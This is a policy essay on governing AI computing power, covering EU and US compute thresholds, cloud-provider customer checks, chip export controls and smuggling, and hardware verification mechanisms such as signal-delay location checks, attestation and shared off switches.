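In the European Union, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds and protect the weights from theft. The Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

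California's law counts the operations from later fine-tuning together with those from the original training run. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and submit risk summaries to the state for models they use internally. A small start-up that spent $24 million on a training run would be exempt from these extra duties but would still have to report serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* names Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier models.

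Congress could suspend parts of these state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that the bill would affect laws on model development. Nobody had formally introduced the bill by early December.

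President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required reports on any cluster able to do 10²⁰ operations a second. About 21,700 Ironwood chips would reach that threshold, and in 90 days at 40% utilisation they could do roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A report on a cluster can reach the government before anyone has trained a model on it. California's law concerns models, so a company that only rents out such a cluster does not have to report it.

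### Identity checks by cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that companies that rent out large amounts of computing power should have duties similar to those of banks, which have to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments.

A provider would first verify who the customer is, including who owns the company. It would then identify the kind of job the customer was running. Training usually keeps many chips busy at a steady rate with constant traffic between them, whereas demand for answering users rises and falls through the day. The provider would also add up the chip-hours to estimate the number of operations. Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing and network management, so they would not have to read the customer's data or code.

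A customer could still avoid the checks by doing half of a 10²⁶-operation run with one provider, saving the weights and finishing with another. Each provider would see 5 × 10²⁵ operations, too few to report, and a regulator would have to combine their records to detect the full run. The system also depends on the provider and the AI developer being separate companies. Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, so it would have to report on itself.

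The Commerce Department had not finalized its 2024 proposal when Biden left office a year later. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Under a voluntary system, reports would come mainly from companies that were already careful. Export rules now require some customer checks, but only for sales connected with countries such as China.

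### Export controls on chips and rented computing

Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send the most advanced AI chips to China. BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 16,000. Ironwood does 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 36,800. The controls therefore apply to fast custom chips as well as GPUs.

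BIS used to refuse nearly all such licences for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chips in January 2026, and Nvidia's H200 can now enter China legally. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to US customers, and require the buyer to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that the licence requirement also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026).

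Until November 2026, however, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that selling computing time did not count as an export. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS began mapping the rentals after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

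The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is about 750 H100s or 326 Ironwood chips. At 40% utilisation, 326 Ironwood chips would do fewer than 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model quickly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that operators must count linked data centres together, which makes it harder to split a large customer among several buildings. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

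Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling. American companies that operate there are exempt if the chip supplier reports the transactions. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly and that the rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. BIS may struggle to enforce the second exemption, because the same chips can also train language models.

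Data centres inside the United States remain outside the rule. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that these data centres provide about 13% of China's remote access to American chips. ByteDance, TikTok's founder, accounts for most of this, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips, though the estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000. If ByteDance accounted for the whole 13%, Chinese companies would be renting about 460,000 such chips worldwide, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly as much computing power as they owned at the end of 2025, so controls on sales alone had left a very large gap.

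### How well export controls have worked

Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, which was the aim of the export controls. Even including smuggled chips, they probably owned no more than 13% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The controls are only part of the reason, since China has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips, to build up its own industry.

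Smuggling is difficult to measure. For *Covert Compute*, a study for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records and trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. The study found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of them, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

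Together these cases come to about $15 million. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggling in 2024 and 2025 is 300,000 H100-equivalents, which would be worth about $9 billion at the $30,000 a chip that the universities paid. The documented cases equal less than 0.2% of that. Kondi thinks they almost certainly understate the problem, but they cannot show whether Epoch AI's estimate is right.

If the estimate is even roughly right, the controls cannot reliably prevent a particular large training run. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 43,000 H100s at 30% utilisation, a seventh of Epoch AI's lowest figure. The smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, so few buyers could do such a run alone. The controls seem better at limiting how many large runs China can carry out than at stopping any particular one.

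The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Rogelberg reports suspicions that it funnelled at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Commerce added it to a trade blacklist on November 23, 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes press reports that Commerce had earlier paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to BIS (2026). If the reports are accurate, concentrated supply can also weaken oversight, because a company large enough to be a useful point of control can pressure its regulator.

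People also disagree about whether strict controls are wise. Anthropic and other supporters argue that AI may soon be able to build better AI without human help, which would make a lead in computing power unusually valuable over the next few years. Jensen Huang and other opponents expect more gradual progress and argue that controls push China to make its own chips, while sales would keep it dependent on American ones.

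Rhodium Group estimated that the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 would be seven times the amount available to Chinese companies under looser controls, and 12 times under strict enforcement. The results for 2030 depend heavily on Chinese manufacturing.

| American computing power in 2030 as a multiple of China's | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
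|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with rentals through American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in both columns. But if Huang is right that controls speed up Chinese production, strict controls with fast Chinese growth should be compared with looser controls with slow growth. Both give the United States a fivefold lead. Strict controls would then produce a larger lead around 2027 but not by 2030, which would be worthwhile only if the next few years matter as much as Anthropic expects.

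### Whether training compute is a good measure of danger

Even a perfect count of operations might not identify the most dangerous models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk."

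DeepSeek-V3 supports her argument. It nearly matched the best models of its time, yet training it took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. More efficient training and distillation will bring other capable models below the threshold.

Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training run, but it can remove a model's safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for it only after using more than a third of the original computing power. A person who fine-tunes an open-weight model to help with cyberattacks would therefore use far less than that.

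Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises another problem. Some models give much better answers if they do more computing on each question, so a user could make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it, though Ord notes that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might not make good use of 100,000 times as much computing. A regulator could count this extra computing toward the threshold, but whether a model exceeded the threshold would then depend on how someone used the model.

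Thresholds can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. A regulator would struggle to examine them all closely. The paper suggests instead covering only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, which it expects to catch 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the workload manageable, but a model could drop off the list once much larger ones had been trained, even though it was no less dangerous.

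Defenders of compute thresholds accept that they are imprecise. Pistillo and Villalobos's *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes them as a way to select models for closer attention, including capability tests. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, but the developer can't test the model's abilities until training has produced a version to test. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore treats capability tests as a supplement to thresholds, not a replacement.

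This answers much of Hooker's objection where the law lets officials correct the filter's mistakes, as it does in the European Union. It is less convincing for small, specialised models. Biden's 2023 order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Seven Ironwood chips could reach that threshold in 90 days, and no regulator could find them by looking for large data centres or unusual chip orders.

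## Whether oversight still works with many chip designers

A rule for Nvidia alone used to cover most of the important AI chips. Regulators must now deal with several designers, some of which also run cloud services and train frontier models. Custom chips make some kinds of oversight harder and others easier.

### Chips that nobody sells

A GPU often changes hands several times. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia sells some chips directly to users and others through server builders such as Dell, or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers. Each sale leaves invoices and shipping papers, which an auditor can use to trace a random sample of chips. But smugglers can forge these papers, and Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does unless Nvidia knew of the reseller's plan.

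A TPU in one of Google's own data centres has a much shorter paper trail. Broadcom supplies the chip, Google installs it, and there is no later sale to record. Google's fleet is therefore harder for outsiders to count, and Epoch AI has to estimate it from Broadcom's revenue. But the chip is less likely to go missing, because it never passes through a reseller and one company is responsible for it. When Google replaces GPUs with TPUs, regulators lose information about how much computing power exists but have less reason to worry about smuggling.

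These differences shrink as cloud companies sell their chips. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) confirms that customers now put TPUs in their own data centres, and Amazon plans to sell Trainium in the same way from late 2027. Several companies can then share responsibility for the same chips. For some of Anthropic's TPUs, an investment company owns the racks and Anthropic leases them, while another company may run the building. A reporting rule has to say which of the three must report, or each may assume that another has done so.

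TPUs are probably less attractive to smugglers than GPUs. They work best in complete racks with Google's own links, and fewer buyers would be able to use them. Better public software for TPUs will reduce this difference.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A regulator who cannot follow a chip through its paperwork could ask the chip itself. A server at a known address sends it a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

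maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The island of Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would put the chip within 400 kilometres. A careful regulator would still use the 600-kilometre limit, because some radio links are faster than fibre.

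Busy networks and indirect cables can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as the key is still inside it, while a slow reply is only a reason to investigate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to combine measurements from several servers to narrow down the chip's location, which matters most near a border.

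*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the method's network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). The method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, since they are switched off.

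Avellar and Grunewald suggest running delay checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Inspectors can check serial numbers on any make of chip, and they need to check only a sample. If 100 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing and inspectors look for 300 chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. They also have to test that the machines work. In a 2026 case, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels after sending the real ones to China.

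### Proof of what a chip is running

Attestation is a signed report of a machine's hardware and the software it is running. When an H100 starts, it checks that Nvidia has approved its firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. It then signs a report with a key Nvidia built into the chip, and a verifier compares the report with a list of approved versions. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on another way to track chips, points out that Nvidia's attestation covers the firmware and security mode but not the chip's location.

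Regulators would want to know much more, such as whether a developer ran a required safety test or kept a training run below a threshold. In principle, a developer could prove this without revealing the model's weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such proofs as still needing research, partly because the secure mode on GPUs did not yet cover jobs that use many chips at once. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips.

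That secure mode is called confidential computing. A computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, which exposes the data to whoever controls the machine. Confidential computing isolates the work in a protected area that even the cloud company cannot read. Google Cloud offers this on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and, as a preview, on one Blackwell model, according to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026).

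Google's TPU 8tx, due in 2027, will bring confidential computing to TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that the 8tx uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, but its host processor, which manages the accelerators, comes from AMD instead of Google. This suggests that a designer can add some security features without designing a new accelerator.

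Confidential computing can also make oversight harder, because a cloud company that cannot read a customer's program cannot inspect it for a regulator. The company can still count chip-hours and measure power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy using such signals together with readings from inside the machines. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work.

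Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 200 of a cloud's 10,000 jobs are training runs and the classifier is right about 95% of jobs of each kind. It would flag 190 training runs and 490 other jobs, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. If the wrongly flagged customers agreed to provide attestation, it could help to clear them without exposing their data.

### Counting operations on the chip

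A meter inside the chip could count operations directly, so a regulator would not have to trust the developer's figures. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them to help programmers find problems, and someone who controls the firmware might be able to alter them.

One proposal would put up to 10,000 small security circuits on each chip. Each circuit would subtract from an allowance as the chip worked and stop part of the chip when the allowance ran out. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Another proposal, FlexHEG, would put a separate processor in a sealed case with the accelerator to monitor everything that goes in and out. It would be easier to protect but might slow the chip down, and nobody has published a measurement of how much.

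A regulator would have to know which chips had worked on the same model, as well as how many operations each one had performed. About 7,000 Ironwood chips can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, but each chip would record only 1.4 × 10²² operations, an ordinary amount for a busy chip. FlexHEG is meant to add up the chips' work without counting any of it twice.

No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years until enough chips have one. If the leading designers started now, such meters would be widespread between about 2032 and the end of 2034.

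The table shows how far each mechanism had progressed by December 2026.

| Mechanism | Available or demonstrated | Announced or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 | Possible requirement for exported chips |
| Signed proof of firmware and security mode | Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Proof that a whole training run followed a rule |
| Confidential computing | Hopper GPUs, with one Blackwell model in preview on Google Cloud | Google's TPU 8tx, due in 2027 |
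| Counting operations | Counters on the H100, not designed for regulation | Tamper-resistant meters |
| Remote off switch | – | Several designs, none ready for use |
| Approval of a training run by several parties | – | Concept only |

Most of this work concerns Nvidia's chips. A regulator could not assume that a TPU or a Trainium chip would pass the same tests, because each designer stores keys and boots its chips in its own way. If one design were easier to tamper with, people who wanted to avoid the rules would choose it. A rule could require every chip above a certain speed, whatever its architecture, to answer a standard challenge. Designers could also share a security component whose design is public, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which would leave a regulator less to examine on each new chip.

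### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some of these checks. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Congressional leaders then agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with two other export-control bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last committee chairman whose approval they needed gave it on December 3.

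The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the text includes the Act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. It had not yet become law.

The committee's March version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that delay checks are only one of about four options and that Commerce decides which to use. Another option is "periodic" inspections, which Rehman thinks should be unannounced because a company that knows the date can prepare. The Act concerns exports, so it would not help monitor chips that stay in the United States, where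 most frontier training takes place.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the Act, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but it already offers customers an optional monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can indicate which country a chip is in.

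Critics also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that any required location feature gives attackers something new to exploit. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Act, replies that delay checks protect privacy and would let the government approve more exports, because officials could verify where the chips ended up. The risk depends largely on what the feature can do. A chip that only signs a random number gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that accepts outside commands to shut down.

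### Control points upstream

Supporters of oversight can reply that the number of designers matters little as long as they all use the same suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* reports that Google's eighth-generation TPUs have two design partners. The chips still depend on TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers.

A regulator could use suppliers' records to check how many chips a designer has made. Epoch AI estimates that, for Nvidia's B200, a wafer holds about 65 dies, 60% of them work and each chip needs two. Ignoring losses in packaging, 1,000 wafers would produce about 19,500 chips. Each chip needs eight stacks of memory, so the total would be 156,000 stacks. A designer that had used that many wafers and stacks but reported only 15,000 chips would have to explain the difference.

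The method is approximate. If 50% to 70% of the dies work, 1,000 wafers could produce 16,250 to 22,750 chips. The records would reveal a large hidden fleet but not a few hundred missing chips, and they would not show where any chip went. The method's main advantage is that the same calculation works for GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, including chips that nobody sells.

Governments could also use these suppliers to make designers include a security feature, by forbidding TSMC to manufacture advanced AI chips without it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that this would be more reliable than adding devices to existing chips, which inspectors would first have to find. The world's computing power has recently grown about 2.65-fold a year. At that rate, chips with the feature would provide 62% of the total one year after the rule took effect (1.65 ÷ 2.65)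 and 86% after two.

The remaining 14% would still be a great deal of computing power. By the end of 2026 designers will have sold roughly 53 million H100-equivalents, and 43,000 H100s are enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Old chips could therefore support many such runs until they wore out or became too expensive to operate.

Most of these suppliers are in Taiwan, the Netherlands or South Korea, so the United States would need those governments to cooperate. Manufacturing may also become less concentrated. Tom's Hardware reports that Google has ordered more than 3 million TPUs from Intel for 2028, after months of testing Intel's advanced packaging. The dies may still come from TSMC if Intel does only the packaging. If Intel also makes the dies, regulators will have a second foundry to monitor, which is manageable because Intel is an American company.

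### Chinese designers and factories

Chinese production is a much greater difficulty. An American law cannot require a location check in a Huawei chip made by a Chinese factory for a Chinese data centre. The Chinese government has also objected to the American bills (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026).

China's share of the world's computing power may stay small for some time, because export rules keep ASML's most advanced machines out of the country. Rhodium Group's forecasts for 2030 imply that under strict American enforcement, China would have between 6% and 17% of the combined US and Chinese total, depending on how fast its chip production grew. Even 6% could train many frontier models by then, so oversight through TSMC and ASML would cover most, but not all, advanced AI.

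Covering the rest would require an agreement with China, and the mechanisms that would help most with a treaty are the least developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that developing them may take about as long as manufacturing remains as concentrated as it is now. Inspections are an exception, since countries could begin them without new technology. China would be unlikely to accept chips controlled only by an American authority, so any shared system would need security features that both sides could examine.

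### Cloud companies as both overseers and overseen

Most of these proposals rely on the large cloud companies to check customers, report suspicious jobs or vouch for their own chips. If Google ran the service that verified TPU attestations, for example, it would be vouching for its own training runs and checking those of its rivals.

The Chip Security Act could give such companies a similar role. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let an American company certify that it still had all its chips, if the Commerce Department was satisfied that it kept them under continuous and secure control. Self-certification is sensible for a data centre that Google runs itself, where smuggling is unlikely, but regulators would learn little from it about what Google was training there.

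Independent verification would reduce the conflict of interest. Lugani and Narjala announced that customers of one of Google's confidential computing services can have Intel check the service's attestations before they release their encryption keys, so they do not have to rely on Google alone. Intel would be a less suitable verifier for TPUs if it also builds them, so a government might prefer one with no stake in chip sales.

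Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit outside auditors, because BIS has too few staff and outdated technology. No accreditation system exists yet. If companies chose and paid their own auditors, an auditor might hesitate to upset a large customer. BIS could instead assign the auditors and charge the companies a fee. Auditors would still have to understand each company's chips, and many people with that knowledge have worked for those companies.

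Even with these safeguards, the cloud companies keep a good deal of influence because they know their systems better than any inspector. But they already know a lot about their customers' work, and without oversight, no one outside the companies checks how they use that knowledge. The objection strongly supports having someone else do the verifying, more than it supports leaving computing power unmonitored.

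### A government with an off switch

A government that could remotely switch off chips to stop a dangerous training run could also stop harmless ones. It might use this power against a foreign country in a trade dispute, or against a company that criticised it. The power would also help a leader who wanted to use AI to seize control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* regards politics as the main obstacle to remote disabling, since many countries would refuse to depend on a switch controlled by another country.

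The danger differs greatly between mechanisms. A location check shows an official roughly where a chip is, but the official still has to investigate and go through the courts. An off switch acts immediately, perhaps before anyone can appeal. *5G CATS* proposes building enforcement into the chip's hardware, which would make rules harder to evade but also make mistaken or abusive orders harder to resist.

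One proposed safeguard is to divide control of a chip's off switch among several governments. Suppose the chip needs a regularly renewed licence to keep working, and k of n governments must sign each renewal. The chip stops if n − k + 1 of them refuse. With five governments and three required signatures, three refusals would stop the chip. If all five had to sign, any one of them could shut it down.

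A high approval requirement for new training runs makes it harder for one government to approve a dangerous project for itself, though it could also let a single member block a harmless one. Nobody has built such a system, and its designers would have to decide who joins and what happens when a member fails to respond.

Governments could also accept less control over chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends tamper-evident chips, which show when someone has interfered with them, over trying to make chips tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors work on a similar principle. The system could also report only whether a chip is inside a permitted region. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed how to keep trusted hardware from becoming a tool for broad surveillance as an unsolved question.

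Delay checks and inspections, the mechanisms closest to use, only provide information, and those that would give a state direct control are years away. Governments can therefore start with reporting and decide about off switches later. But a reporting system would make stronger controls easier to add, so the law should set its limits from the start.

### Signs that oversight is getting easier or harder

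If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the first sign of whether oversight still works will be which options the Commerce Department chooses. Delay checks on every advanced chip sent abroad would require Google and Amazon to show that their chips can do what the H100 has done. If Commerce accepts companies' own certificates for most chips, it will learn little new. Foster plans for his next bill to require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Unless the wording also covers TPUs and Trainium, buyers could avoid the law by switching chips.

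Oversight will remain fairly simple if most TPUs and Trainium chips go to a few dozen large customers who keep them for their whole working life. A busy market in used TPUs, with brokers and small resellers, would give regulators the same problems they have with GPUs. The TPU 8tx will be a useful test of attestation, especially if Google lets an outside verifier check it and extends the secure mode to jobs that use thousands of chips.

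Oversight through upstream suppliers depends largely on how much of the world's new AI computing power comes from Chinese factories. If Huawei's share stays near the 3% it had in late 2025, those suppliers will remain effective control points. If Chinese factories reached 15% or 20%, their output would be enough for many frontier training runs outside the oversight system. A second foundry in the United States would affect oversight much less.

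Changes in how models are trained could weaken oversight regardless of who makes the chips. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights, far smaller than frontier models, using computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. If someone trained a frontier model this way, regulators could no longer rely on finding large data centres, and records of individual chips would become much more important.
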